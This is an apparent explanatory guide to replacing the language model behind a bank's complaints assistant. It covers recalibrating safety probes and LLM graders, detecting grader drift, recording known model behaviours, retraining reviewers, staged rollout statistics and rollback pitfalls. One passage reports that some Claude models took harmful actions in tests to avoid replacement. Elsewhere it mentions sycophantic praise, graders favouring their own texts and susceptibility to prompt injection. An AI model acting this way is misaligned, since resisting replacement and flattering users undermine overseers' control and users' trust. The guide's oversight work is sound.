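The average score can hide these changes. Gemma's average hardly moved because lower scores for weak proposals offset higher scores for strong ones. The new Gemma also separated sound proposals from flawed ones better than the old one did, so the upgrade may be worth having, but its scores aren't comparable with the old ones. The Mistral grader still wrote specific comments on each proposal but gave nearly all of them the same mark. This didn't happen on code reviews, and rewording the prompt partly restored the range of scores on proposals. A grader therefore needs to be checked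 on the task the bank uses it for.

All three upgrades also replaced between 37% and 59% of the proposals ranked in the top 30%. Some of this turnover is noise, since a grader run twice on the same proposals doesn't give identical scores. Turnover was between 12 and 35 percentage points higher after an upgrade than when the researchers reran the same version.

### Bridging two graders

To connect the old and new scores, the bank needs a set of answers that both graders have marked. Suppose the old grader gave June's replies an average of 4.1 out of 5, and the new grader gives July's an average of 3.8. On a chart, the assistant appears to have become worse. The bank then has the new grader mark June's stored replies, and their average is 3.7:

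change in the assistant = 3.8 − 3.7 = +0.1

change in the grader = 3.7 − 4.1 = −0.4

The assistant seems to have improved slightly, and the fall comes from the grader. The old grader's marks for June are already in the log, so the comparison doesn't require rerunning it. But to find out how much of the disagreement is noise, the bank should run the old grader again on the same replies while that grader is still available.

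A single correction of 0.4 is enough only if the order of the answers has held. Zhang and Yang propose a check of about 200 calls to the graders, on items that range from clearly good to clearly bad, with three questions asked in this order:

1. Does one score account for more than half the items, or does the new grader barely separate good items from bad? If so, don't use it.
2. Do the two graders agree on the ranking less well than each agrees with itself on a second run? If so, score everything again.
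3. Do more than 10% of items land on a different side of the pass mark? If so, adjust the scale.

These limits were set after most of the data had been seen, then tested on two new pairs of graders. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4, and the check correctly showed that an adjustment was needed. But it understated the problem: only 12.5% of the check's items switched between pass and fail, compared with 33% in the larger pool, where 19% still switched after the adjustment. A bank that uses pass marks to approve a model shouldn't rely on the adjustment for its most serious categories, where people can mark the answers directly.

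A provider may also change a grader without notice. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) describes a way to detect this by having the current grader repeatedly re-score a fixed set of answers that people have marked. Because the answers and the human marks stay the same, only a change in the grader can systematically move the gap between its scores and the human marks. In Li's experiment, the obvious approach of running a statistical test at the 5% level after every new score raised a false alarm in 75% of runs where nothing had changed.

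Li's method works like a series of fair bets. It starts with a stake of 1, and each re-scored answer multiplies the stake by

e = 1 + λ(q₀ − g)

where g is the gap between the grader's score and the human mark, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, q₀ is the average gap at the start, and λ is the size of the bet, chosen before the answer is scored. If the grader hasn't changed, e averages 1 and the stake has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, no matter how often anyone looks. If the gap has moved, the bets tend to win and the stake grows. A second series of bets watches for movement in the other direction, and the alarm level rises to keep the overall risk the same.

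The method correctly identified the grader as the cause in all 60 runs where Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro, and in 110 of 120 runs where a stricter prompt had made the product appear to be getting worse. But if the product and the grader change at about the same time, the method is designed to attribute the problem to the grader, so a real decline in the product can go unnoticed for a while. The bank should therefore avoid upgrading its grader in the same weeks it replaces its model.

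### A recheck in order of cost

The bank can start with the checks that take the least effort and go further only where those reveal a problem or are inconclusive. It has to run any check that needs the incumbent or the old grader before the provider retires them.

1. **List every monitor and grader, with what it reads and who runs it.** This takes a few hours. A filter that reads only customers' words needs little more than a test that it still runs. For the probe, the bank asks the provider whether it has been refitted to the candidate.
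2. **Count flags on stored harmless messages.** The provider runs 5,000 of them through the candidate with the old threshold, where about 50 flags would be normal. If there are more than 75, the reviewers would probably exceed their limit of 300 a day. If there are fewer than 25, the probe may be missing harmful messages.
3. **Re-set the threshold if the count is wrong.** The same scores are enough for this. A second batch of harmless messages, which played no part in choosing the threshold, shows whether the new one works.
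4. **Run known harmful messages through the candidate.** The bank needs these even if the flag count looks normal, since a count on harmless messages can't show what the probe misses. With 300 messages and detection near 70%, the result is accurate to about five points either way.
5. **Compare the graders on a common set.** This costs about 200 calls for an upgraded grader. If the grader is unchanged, the main expense is the time people spend marking the candidate's answers.
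6. **Refit or realign the probe if detection is still too low.** A message that was harmful last year is still harmful, so if the bank kept its labelled training messages, the provider can fit a new probe to the candidate without new labels. Realignment is the alternative if those messages are gone. Either way, the bank repeats steps 2 to 4, because both repairs can move the flag rate.
7. **Collect new labels.** This costs the most, and some monitors can't avoid it. A probe that predicts whether the model's own reply will be unsafe needs labels for the candidate's replies, because the incumbent's were different.

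An organisation with dozens of probes may not be able to check them all at once. Duan trained a statistical model to predict which ones an update would damage, using only information available beforehand. When only 30% of the cases could be rechecked, following its ranking caught up to 38 percentage points more of the failures than simpler rankings or random choice. It predicted results less well for a language model that was not in its training data, and Duan recommends it only for deciding which probes to check first.

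## Passing on what people knew about the old model

Even after the monitors work on the candidate, the people who review their flags will have learned the job on the incumbent. The bank's reviewers read each flagged conversation and decide whether to let the assistant's reply stand or correct it. They have written down very little of what they know. For example, they know that the incumbent confuses the two holders of a joint account, and that a wrong refund date needs a phone call while a clumsy apology can wait.

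Reviewers also know what the old model's mistakes look like. Suppose it is vague when it guesses, so that 80% of its wrong replies contain a phrase like "usually within a few days", and reviewers check every reply of that kind. If 10% of its replies are wrong, reviewers miss only the 2% that are wrong but don't sound vague. The new model gets 8% of replies wrong, but it usually guesses in confident, exact sentences, so only a quarter of its wrong replies sound vague. Reviewers who kept checking only vague replies would miss errors in 6% of replies, three times as many as before, even though the new model makes fewer mistakes.

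### When a better model makes the team worse

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor who uses a system that predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will return to hospital. After a year she has learned to trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but errs on elderly patients. The system's errors fall from 50 to 20 in 1,000 cases, but she may have caught many of the old errors, and she has no reason to check for the new ones because she still trusts the system on elderly patients.

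To study this effect, Bansal and colleagues built a game in which crowd workers inspected objects with an AI partner named Marvin, which recommended "defective" or "not defective". Players who accepted a recommendation earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. They could instead compute the answer, which was always correct but earned nothing. The true answers were random, so players couldn't learn to judge the objects themselves and could learn only which kinds of objects Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares.

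The game lasted 150 rounds, and after 75 the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. For one group, Marvin still made mistakes on the same kind of object, but less often. Another group got a compatible update, which introduced no new errors. For example, Marvin might now make mistakes only on small blue squares. The remaining players got an incompatible update, after which Marvin made mistakes on objects it used to get right.

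A simplified version of the game shows how much depends on habit. Suppose a fifth of the objects are blue squares, Marvin at first gets all of them wrong and everything else right, and players have learned to compute blue squares and accept Marvin's answers on the rest.

| Marvin errs on | Old habits earn, per round | Perfect habits earn, per round |
|---|---|---|
| All blue squares (no update) | 3.2 cents | 3.2 cents |
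| Three-quarters of the blue squares | 3.2 cents | 3.4 cents |
| Other objects only, 15% of the total | 0.2 cents | 3.4 cents |

A player who adapts perfectly gains 0.2 cents a round from the better model, and one who doesn't adapt can lose 3 cents. The last row is an extreme case, because a real update would probably leave some of the old errors in place.

The results were consistent with this arithmetic. Compatible updates improved performance, but teams that got the incompatible update did worse than teams that got no update, even though the updated AI was more accurate. Performance dropped when the incompatible update arrived, then settled again as players learned the new pattern.

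Players in the game found out after every round whether they had chosen well, while a reviewer at the bank may hear about a mistake weeks later or never, so relearning at the bank could take much longer. But reviewers can also check a reply against the bank's rules, so they depend less than players did on remembering where the model errs. The size of the loss also depends on the payoffs, and Bansal and colleagues deliberately set a high penalty for mistakes to imitate high-stakes decisions.

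One measure of compatibility is the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model also gets right. For the bank, this is 1,700 / 1,800, or 94.4%, and the remaining 5.6% is the negative flip rate. In simulated updates to classifiers that predicted reoffending, loan default and death in hospital, retraining on 5,000 examples instead of 200 improved the predictions, but compatibility was only 40% to 76%.

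Bansal and colleagues also define a local form of compatibility, which counts only the cases where a particular user trusts the AI and is sometimes more useful to an overseer than a stricter score. The bank can apply this to its 100 negative flips by asking reviewers which kinds of complaint they skim. If 30 of the flips are complaints about joint accounts, which everyone reads closely, the other 70 deserve attention first. Reviewers will give different answers because each has seen different failures, so the bank can ask each one separately. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) extends the training method of Bansal and colleagues to individual users, and in one set of results the improvement ranged from about 4% for some users to 60% for another.

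Reviewers' and customers' memories of the incumbent are a poor standard for judging the candidate, because people seem to expect more as better models appear. *ChatGPT kiedyś odpowiadał lepiej?*, a report in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, describes an analysis by Zihan Chen, Di Zhu and Lei Nico Zheng of votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. They studied more than 1.2 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024. For the same pairs of unchanged models, the share of voters who chose "both are bad" rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, among both returning users and newcomers. The rise appeared at every level of question difficulty, so harder questions probably don't explain it. If complaints rise after the switch, the bank should show staff old and new replies side by side, without labels, before concluding that the candidate is worse.

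### How long a warning lasts

Some of what reviewers believe comes from articles and training courses about language models in general. These are often out of date when they appear. Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* (2026) gives the example of a study on the ethics of AI therapy whose models included GPT-3 and Claude 3 Haiku. *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* (Turner, 2026) cites an April 2026 paper that used GPT-4o to compare students with "generative AI", two months after OpenAI had withdrawn that model from ChatGPT.

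Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, measured how quickly such findings go out of date. They took 50 widely cited findings about language models and repeated each test on 20 models from eight developers, released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend to the size of the effect by release date and estimated what was left of it on 30 September 2026:

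e = size of the effect in current models / size of the effect in the original paper

A finding counted as expired if e was 0.2 or less.

| Verdict | Findings, of 50 | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 | Miscounting letters, inventing citations, leaking private details from meeting summaries |
| Weakened | 17 | Falling for prompt injection (instructions hidden in a document), graders' preference for longer answers |
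| Persists | 8 | Mostly preferences and judgements rather than failures of ability |
| Strengthened | 3 | Graders' preference for their own texts, praise that follows the user's preference, uneven "random" numbers |

UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*, relaying coverage by the journal Nature, reports that the traits that disappeared lasted an average of about 16 months from publication. The tendency to overcomplicate simple maths problems faded in about a month and a half, while that of describing Black women disproportionately often as resilient lasted more than three years.

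Queen and Zou published the work on their own website without peer review, so no independent referee has checked the 50 replications. Turner argues, fairly, that months of review would probably have made the results stale. A typical warning probably takes longer to expire than the 16-month average, which leaves out every finding that hasn't expired. A finding from late 2025 could be included only if it expired within a year.

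Widely cited faults are also the ones developers are most likely to have heard of and trained away. Nobody outside the bank knows that its assistant confuses joint account holders, so the bank has less reason to expect the next model to have fixed that. Each verdict describes a trend, so a finding can expire while the effect stays strong in some models, possibly including the bank's candidate.

Two of the results suggest that current models have largely stopped abandoning a correct answer when a user challenges it, but adjust their praise to the user's preferences more than before. A reviewer who remembers only that "the model is sycophantic" would be right about a new model's praise but mostly wrong about how it responds to a challenge. Warnings therefore need to describe a particular behaviour precisely enough for someone to test it.

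A warning that no longer applies to new models may still matter in practice. In 2023, 55% of the references ChatGPT produced in one study were fake, and Queen and Zou found that recent models such as Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invent any. Yet The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* reports an audit of 2.47 million biomedical papers by Maxim Topaz and colleagues, in which fabricated references rose from about 4 per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 56.9 in early 2026. Papers take months to appear, many more people now write with language models, and some of them use older ones. Paper mills may also have contributed. If the bank's staff use an older model for their own letters, the warning still applies to them after the assistant has changed.

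### What GPT-4o's users missed

Customers can also notice losses that no reviewer would record as a fault. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, restored it after users objected, and retired it there on 13 February 2026 with about two weeks' notice. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) studied the protest movement, Keep4o, through 61,846 public posts on X with its hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026. Wu used GPT-4o mini to sort the posts by theme, by users' reasons for keeping GPT-4o, and by their demands.

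Besides asking for continued access, users described a way of interacting, and in some cases a relationship, that had formed over long use and that the replacement didn't continue. They also disputed OpenAI's decisions and described changes to GPT-4o while it was still in service. Some of those changes may have come from the system around the model. In September 2025 OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model during a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen. Wu concludes that a technical successor doesn't necessarily replace the old model effectively for its users.

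Wu sampled posts under a hashtag calling for the old model to be kept, so the sample can show what objectors missed about that model but not how many users objected. People who preferred GPT-5 or never noticed the change had little reason to use the hashtag, and one committed user could post hundreds of times. Wu also left out replies and reposts, and couldn't collect posts that users had deleted or protected.

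The provider may also have deliberately removed something that some users miss. OpenAI listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" as an improvement of GPT-5 over GPT-4o. The bank could face a smaller version of this conflict if its customers liked the incumbent's long, sympathetic replies and the candidate's are brisk. It should record the difference and decide which style it wants, rather than treat every complaint about the change as a fault to fix.

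### A register of known behaviours

The bank can keep a register of what its staff know about the old model, with one entry for each behaviour they have learned to expect. Each entry needs a description, the inputs that trigger the behaviour, the model version and date of the observation, and the behaviour's current status. A public example on the forum LessWrong, *rare llm behaviours*, lists oddities such as the tendency of several GPT-5 models to use goblin metaphors, with the versions affected. Its author would like to turn the list into an evaluation so that others can reproduce the behaviours, but hasn't had time. Without such an evaluation, staff can't tell from the register whether an entry is still true.

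Reviewers' corrections are the best place to start, because people often can't state the rules they follow. If staff rewrote 60 replies about refunds last quarter, the bank can look for a pattern in those replies. It should then interview reviewers one at a time and add every past incident to the record, with the original conversation as a test case once names and account numbers have been replaced. Someone should reproduce each behaviour on the old model before adding it. Some of what reviewers believe will rest on two or three memorable cases, and a rule that was never true of the old model shouldn't affect how anyone interprets the new one.

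The team turns each entry into a test, runs it on both models and marks the behaviour as persisting, gone or changed. An invented entry for the complaints assistant might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Description | Gives a date for a refund that nobody has approved |
| Triggering inputs | The customer reports a double payment and asks twice when the money will arrive |
| First seen | Incumbent snapshot, 12 March 2026, after 14 customers complained |
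| What reviewers look for | An exact number of days with no case reference |
| Test | 20 stored conversations, 10 runs each; a reply fails if it gives a date |
| Incumbent | 24 failures in 200 runs (12%) |
| Candidate | 3 failures in 200 runs (1.5%), but 31 replies state that the refund "has been approved" |
| Status | Changed |
| Action | Add a test for false approvals; reviewers read every refund reply for four weeks |

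The candidate's failure rate is an eighth of the incumbent's, so by Queen and Zou's standard the behaviour would have expired. Only someone who read the replies would notice that the candidate makes a different false promise, and makes it more often. The bank should therefore have a person read a sample of the candidate's replies for every entry, including entries that pass.

A relative standard like Queen and Zou's is also too lenient for serious faults. If the incumbent disclosed account details in 5% of runs of a test and the candidate does so in 1%, the rate has fallen by four-fifths but is still unacceptable. Such a fault should count as "gone" only if the candidate meets the limit the bank has already set for that category. Entries marked as gone stay in the register as tests, because the behaviour may return in a later model.

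With 40 entries, ten conversations each and five runs per conversation, the register adds 2,000 answers per model to the bank's 12,400. The bank can use more runs for the serious entries and fewer for those about style.

### Retraining the reviewers

Bansal and colleagues doubt that retraining users can solve the problem alone, because developers may update a system too often for repeated training to be practical, an update can change many things at once, and the changes often can't be summarised in a way people understand. A register partly avoids the last difficulty because it lists only behaviours that staff already know, and the comparisons before release identify some of the new ones. The register still can't fully describe how the candidate differs from the old model.

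Displaying the model's confidence beside each reply might take less work, but before reviewers relied on these scores, the bank would have to check that they match how often the candidate is right. Bansal and colleagues note that confidence scores can help users decide when to trust a system, but that they often don't match its accuracy.

Practice on the candidate's mistakes is more promising, since the players in the game recovered by seeing where Marvin now erred. If a fault affects one in 100 flagged conversations, a reviewer who reads 50 a day will need about four working weeks to see ten examples. A training set can supply ten in a morning, with the correct verdict after each. The bank could give every reviewer 60 of the candidate's replies, half of them wrong, and compare their results with those on a similar set from the incumbent. A reviewer who catches 25 of the incumbent's 30 errors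 but only 15 of the candidate's needs more practice. The session should also cover faults that the candidate no longer has, or reviewers will keep looking for them.

Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding goals for human oversight: taking over when the system fails, detecting its errors, and relying on it well enough that person and system together outperform either alone. The bank's reviewers can probably take over a conversation on the first day, because that depends on knowing about complaints, but detecting errors depends more on knowing the candidate. Gaube and colleagues also warn that badly designed oversight can leave people responsible for harm they have no real means of preventing. Managers who expect the usual daily number of reviews in the first week would put reviewers in roughly that position.

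For a set period after the switch, the bank should also have people read conversations that no monitor flagged and that reviewers wouldn't pick out by habit. On a normal day, its reviewers can read 100 conversations beyond the flagged ones. If they choose these at random for 20 working days, they will read 2,000 conversations and have a 98% chance of seeing at least one example of a fault that occurs once in 500. Each new fault goes into the register. Four weeks is a reasonable first choice, and the bank should extend it if the final week still produces new entries or if reviewers still catch fewer errors than they did with the old model.

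Some organisations change models too quickly for this to work. TechRadar's *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* reports figures from Vercel, a company whose gateway gives developers access to many models. Teams stay with a new model for about four weeks on average, and Vercel puts a model's half-life in use at about six weeks. Vercel's customers can switch very easily, so they probably aren't typical of banks. But an organisation that replaced its model every month would always be under closer review, and its reviewers would rarely have time to learn any model well. It would have to rely on checks that don't depend on familiarity, or skip some releases.

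### Keeping the old model within reach

The register works best while both models are available, because when the candidate gives a surprising reply, staff can check whether the incumbent would have written the same thing. The incumbent's remaining time depends mostly on the provider's notice period. Before the shutdown, the bank should run every register test on the incumbent and store the full replies with the scores, since a later reviewer may want to look for something that nobody scored.

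Outside researchers lose more when access ends, because they can no longer repeat an old result or test a new explanation of it. For example, many users knew a version of GPT-4o that developers could call through the alias chatgpt-4o-latest. In March 2025 OpenAI planned to bring that version's improvements to a dated snapshot, but Wu records that the most recent fixed snapshot of GPT-4o is still the one from November 2024. OpenAI removed the alias on 17 February 2026, so an outsider who wants to check what Keep4o's supporters wrote about that version can study old transcripts but can't query the model again.

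In November 2025 Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of every model it has publicly released for at least as long as the company exists, except in extreme cases. Its reasons were that some users value particular models, that researchers can still learn from old ones, that some Claude models had taken harmful actions in tests to avoid replacement, and that models might have morally relevant interests. It also promised to interview models before retirement and record any preferences they have about future models. In early 2026 it went further with Claude Opus 3, keeping it available to paying subscribers after its retirement and offering API access on request.

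Preserving a retired model's weights makes later access possible but doesn't give researchers that access. Anthropic says it still retires models because the cost and complexity of serving them to the public grow roughly in line with their number. A researcher who wants to repeat a 2025 experiment on a retired Claude model needs the company to run the model again, and may also need the system prompt and filters used at the time. Giving qualified researchers a few thousand requests a month would cost much less than serving the public and would cover most replications. Researchers can avoid depending on the company by using open-weight models, which they can store themselves, but their results would then describe those models rather than the ones most people use.

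## Switching over in stages and being able to go back

Once the probe works on the candidate and the reviewers have practised on its mistakes, the bank can start moving customers. If it moved all of them in one evening, any fault that the tests missed would be present in 20,000 conversations a day. A gradual switch starts with a shadow run, in which the candidate answers copies of live requests and customers see only the incumbent's replies. The bank then gives the candidate a small share of real conversations, raises the share in steps, and keeps the incumbent available for a while after the candidate has taken over.

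### What the bank learns at each stage

| Stage | What the bank can learn | What it can't learn |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow run on all traffic | Speed, cost, format errors and flag rates on today's requests | How customers respond, or what the candidate's actions would cause |
| 1% of conversations | Whether customers accept the replies, and whether real actions work | How often rare faults occur, or how the system copes with full load |
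| 5%, then 25% | Smaller differences from the incumbent, and less common faults | Slow effects, such as complaints that customers reopen a month later |
| Full service | Faults that depend on load or on unusual customers | Whether a change comes from the model or from customers, since nobody is left on the incumbent |
| Incumbent retired | Whether any part of the system still depended on it | Anything about the incumbent that nobody recorded |

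A shadow run uses the bank's live connection to the provider, so unlike a replay of past conversations, it shows how long replies take at the busiest hour. It roughly doubles what the bank pays for models. Like a replay, it tests only single replies. The bank also has to intercept the candidate's actions, or a customer could end up with two recorded complaints. A shadow run can check that a request to record a complaint is valid, but not what would have happened after it.

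When real traffic starts, the bank should assign customers to a version at random and keep each customer on that version. If it assigned each message separately instead, both models would write parts of the same conversation, and nobody could tell which one had upset the customer.

### How long a rare failure takes to appear

If a failure occurs in a share p of conversations, the chance of at least one case in n conversations is:

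1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a failure occurs in a fraction p of conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once reaches 95% after about 3 / p conversations. For a failure that occurs once in 5,000 conversations, that is about 15,000 conversations. At a bank that handles 20,000 conversations a day, the new model would take 75 days to reach that number with 1% of the traffic and 18 hours with all of it.

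| The failure occurs once in | 1% of traffic | 5% | 25% | All traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 conversations | 1.5 days | 7 hours | 1.4 hours | 22 minutes |
| 1,000 | 15 days | 3 days | 14 hours | 4 hours |
| 5,000 | 75 days | 15 days | 3 days | 18 hours |
| 100,000 | 4 years | 10 months | 2 months | 15 days |

Suppose the bank sends the candidate 1%, then 5%, then 25% of traffic for five days each before switching over fully. The chance that the one-in-5,000 failure has occurred at least once is 18% after the 1% stage, 70% after the 5% stage and over 99% after the 25% stage. The 25% stage provides most of the evidence about rare failures, so skipping it to save time would be unwise.

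The bank must also recognise the failure when it occurs. If customers or monitors notice only one case in five, the bank needs about 75,000 conversations, or 375 days at 1%. On average, five customers then suffer the failure for each case the bank notices, whatever the candidate's share of the traffic. A small share limits the further harm done while the bank confirms the fault and goes back to the old model. If that takes a week, a one-in-5,000 failure occurs 28 more times at full traffic, but probably not at all at 1%.

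Some faults show up only when someone reads the conversation carefully. Giving the candidate more traffic exposes more customers to these faults without helping reviewers find them sooner. The bank's reviewers can read 100 unflagged conversations a day. That is half of the candidate's conversations at the 1% stage and one in 200 at full service, but reading 15,000 takes 150 days at either stage.

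The shadow run is the only stage that tests the candidate at full volume without harming customers. In a week the candidate would answer 140,000 copied conversations, which gives a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs about once in 47,000 conversations. No team can read that many replies, so this works only for failures that a program can recognise, such as giving an account number that doesn't belong to the customer.

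Staged rollout is well suited to catching faults that are fairly common, easy to notice and possible to put right. Before the rollout, the bank has to test for any failure it can't accept even once, such as disclosing another customer's details, and for failures customers wouldn't recognise, such as wrong advice that sounds helpful. It also has to test resistance to deliberate attacks, because fraudsters may not be among the first 1% of customers and may need weeks to find a new weakness.

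### Moving on, holding and going back

*AI Application Operations* (Jönsson, Tiger and colleagues, 2026) sets out a framework based on interviews and workshops with Swedish companies and public agencies. It recommends delivering AI applications in stages, with a threshold fixed in advance for each step, and giving the most weight to evidence from late stages and from use after release. Relying most on late evidence seems right for judging whether a system is useful, but it is less suitable for severe failures, where that evidence is harm customers have already suffered.

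The bank might fix these rules before the first customer meets the candidate:

| Decision | Condition | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Move on | The stage has run for its planned time and volume, the candidate's own figures meet every limit, and reviewers can explain each serious fault | The manager responsible for the assistant and the head of the review team, together |
| Hold | There are too few conversations to judge, or a difference that nobody can explain | Either of them |
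| Go back | One confirmed disclosure of another customer's details, more than 2% of replies that the bank's software can't read, or more flags than reviewers can handle for two days running | Whoever is on duty, without asking |

Rolling back should require less authority than moving forward, because a needless rollback usually sets the switch back a few days, while a late one can harm customers. An employee who has to wake a director at night to approve it will tend to wait for more evidence. Every hold needs an end date, or the bank may still be relying on the old model when the provider shuts it down.

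The number of conversations a stage needs depends on what it is meant to detect. Suppose 4% of the incumbent's customers complain about a reply and the candidate's true rate is 5%. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference, the bank needs about 2,600 of the candidate's conversations, which takes 13 days if the candidate handles 1% of all conversations and less than three days if it handles 5%. A five-day stage at 1% can reveal only large, obvious faults.

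Repeated checks require a stricter significance level than the usual 5%. Checking ten measures daily for 15 days makes 150 checks, and at a significance level of 0.1% per check, the chance of at least one false alarm during the rollout is about 14%.

GitLab's public *Model Migration Process* assigns roles for changing the models behind the many AI features in its software development platform. A central team adds each new model to the company's systems and checks that the infrastructure supports it. The team that owns each feature adjusts the prompts, runs the evaluations, plans and monitors the rollout, and handles incidents. This team controls the switch with a feature flag, a setting that can turn a change on for chosen users and off again without a new software release. Product managers advise on the rollout plan, but the feature team is accountable for it.

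With this arrangement, the people who know a feature best see the effects of the change first. But the same team judges its own work, and the process has no numerical criteria. Teams are supposed to increase the share gradually and remove the flag once the model is stable, but the process doesn't define "stable". That may be enough for code suggestions, which a programmer reads before using, but a bank needs numerical criteria and the agreement of someone who doesn't benefit from finishing on time.

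### Two versions behind one dashboard

During the overlap, combined figures can conceal a serious fault in the candidate. Suppose the bank's software can't read 0.5% of the incumbent's replies and 5% of the candidate's, counting one reply per conversation. At the 1% stage, a typical day looks like this:

| | Conversations | Unreadable replies | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 19,800 | 99 | 0.5% |
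| Candidate | 200 | 10 | 5% |
| Combined | 20,000 | 109 | 0.55% |

The combined daily count is usually 100, and chance alone moves it by about ten in either direction, so 109 looks normal. Separate counts for each model make the problem obvious, because the incumbent would have produced about one unreadable reply in 200 conversations.

Alerts have the same weakness. If the bank set an alert to go off at 150 unreadable replies a day, the candidate could fail in a quarter of its conversations without triggering it, because the total would be only 149. Alerts for the candidate should use rates calculated on its own traffic. The probe also needs a separate threshold for each version while both are running.

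Switching is more complicated if the system passes requests to a fallback model when the usual one is overloaded or refuses to answer. If the candidate refuses 3% of requests at full service, the fallback answers 600 conversations a day, probably including the most sensitive ones. If the system logs these replies as the candidate's, the candidate gets credit for answers it didn't give. The fallback may also be a model that nobody has evaluated since last year, or it may be the incumbent, which will stop working the day the provider retires it.

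A trial on 1% of traffic rarely causes an overload, so the overload fallback may not be used until the candidate model is in full service and traffic is heavy. The bank can trigger the fallback beforehand by blocking the candidate in a test environment and running stored messages. In live service, the bank should log which model wrote each reply and set an alert on the fallback's share of replies.

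### Faults in serving the model

Customers can get worse answers during a rollout although the new weights are sound. In August and early September 2025 this happened to users of several Claude models. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the decline to three bugs in the software that serves the models:

- A routing error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for very long inputs. It began on 5 August with 0.8% of requests. On 29 August Anthropic made a routine change to how it spread the load between servers, and two days later the share peaked at 16%.
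- A misconfiguration on 25 August sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that hardly ever fit the context. Some users who wrote in English found Thai or Chinese characters in the reply.
- New code for selecting tokens exposed a bug in a compiler, the program that translates code into machine instructions. The bug sometimes discarded the most probable token. A workaround from December 2024 had masked it, and Anthropic removed the workaround in the belief that it had fixed the cause.

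Anthropic already released changes to small groups first and used benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks by engineers. The evaluations missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Anthropic couldn't easily connect the reports to particular changes, and its privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations. Willison, a software developer, writes in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* that such complaints often prove unfounded, which helps explain why a company might be slow to act on them.

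The routing error also shows that a fault can grow long after a release. For more than three weeks it affected under 1% of requests on Anthropic's own service, and then a change unrelated to any new model multiplied that share by up to twenty. Routing was "sticky", so once a request went to the wrong server, the user's later requests were likely to go there too. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in that period had at least one misrouted message. The compiler bug occurred only at certain batch sizes (the number of requests a server processes together), so a provider testing under light load could easily miss it.

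If the candidate's quality drops during the rollout, the bank should look for a serving fault before rejecting the model. It can check inexpensively by sending the failing requests many times to the same model on another host. Two of Anthropic's three bugs didn't affect outside platforms, and the routing error never affected more than 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock. Anthropic now plans to run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems. The bank can do something similar by sending 100 of its test items through the live service every day, including after the rollout.

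The decline in Claude Code in March and April 2026 didn't come from the model weights either. Anthropic introduced its instruction to write shorter answers on 16 April, together with Claude Opus 4.7, but the instruction also applied to Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic later measured a 3% drop in both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Comparing the old and new models that week would not have revealed the drop, because both had got worse. The bank should therefore compare each version with its own earlier figures as well as with the other version, and keep prompts, filters and tools unchanged until the rollout is over.

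Anthropic has since promised gradual rollouts and soak periods for changes that could make its models less capable. In a soak period, a change runs at a limited scale for a set time before a wider release, because some faults take a while to develop. The bug that discarded Claude's earlier reasoning affected only sessions resumed after a break, and two unrelated internal experiments made it harder to reproduce. If complaints typically take two weeks to settle, the bank should follow the customers from the 1% stage for at least that long, even after raising the share.

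### What makes a rollback fail

A rollback sends traffic back to the incumbent model, so it works only if that model is still available. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* states that requests to a retired model fail with an error. Google, like some hosts, sometimes redirects them to another model instead. On 8 October 2026 Google deprecated Gemini 3.7 Flash, which it had released eight weeks earlier, and began routing requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. A customer who had moved to 3.8, found a fault and changed the model name back to 3.7 would still have received answers from 3.8. After any rollback, the bank should compare new answers with its stored sample of the incumbent's answers to confirm which model is responding.

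Changes to the format of requests or responses can prevent a return to the old model even when it is still running. In May 2026 Google gave developers 33 days' warning that it would remove the old response format of its Interactions API, one of the interfaces to its models. After the removal, software restored from before the change would have tried to read the model's output from the wrong place. Anthropic's API version of 21 October 2026 rejects three settings for random sampling, including temperature, for every model. If the bank adopts that version along with the candidate and later switches back only the model, it can no longer run the incumbent at the temperature it used in its tests.

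Prompts cause a similar problem. The bank may have rewritten its system prompt for the candidate, and it may never have approved the incumbent for release with the new prompt. GitLab keeps prompt versions behind feature flags, so a team can turn an old prompt back on. The bank should roll back the model, prompt, settings, filters and probe threshold together. Both models also need to be able to read the bank's records, since a complaint that the candidate opened on Monday may go back to the incumbent on Tuesday.

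After a month of full service, reviewers have learned to look for the candidate's mistakes, and customers may have received answers from it that the incumbent wouldn't act on. Going back then amounts to another replacement, so reviewers need the register of the incumbent's known faults again.

Users' habits also led OpenAI to bring back GPT-4o in August 2025, soon after GPT-5 had replaced it in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI (2026), some paying users had asked for more time to move important uses, such as developing creative ideas, and preferred the old model's conversational style and warmth. The rollback was partial, since GPT-5 stayed in service. GPT-4o was still available through the API, which presumably made it easier to bring back.

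OpenAI used the extra time to give GPT-4o's successors, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, more adjustable personalities. It announced GPT-4o's final removal once only 0.1% of users were choosing it each day, which on a service as large as ChatGPT could still be several hundred thousand people. OpenAI could have planned this overlap from the start, rather than adding it after users protested. For the second removal, it let business and education customers keep GPT-4o inside their customised assistants until 3 April 2026, seven weeks longer than everyone else.

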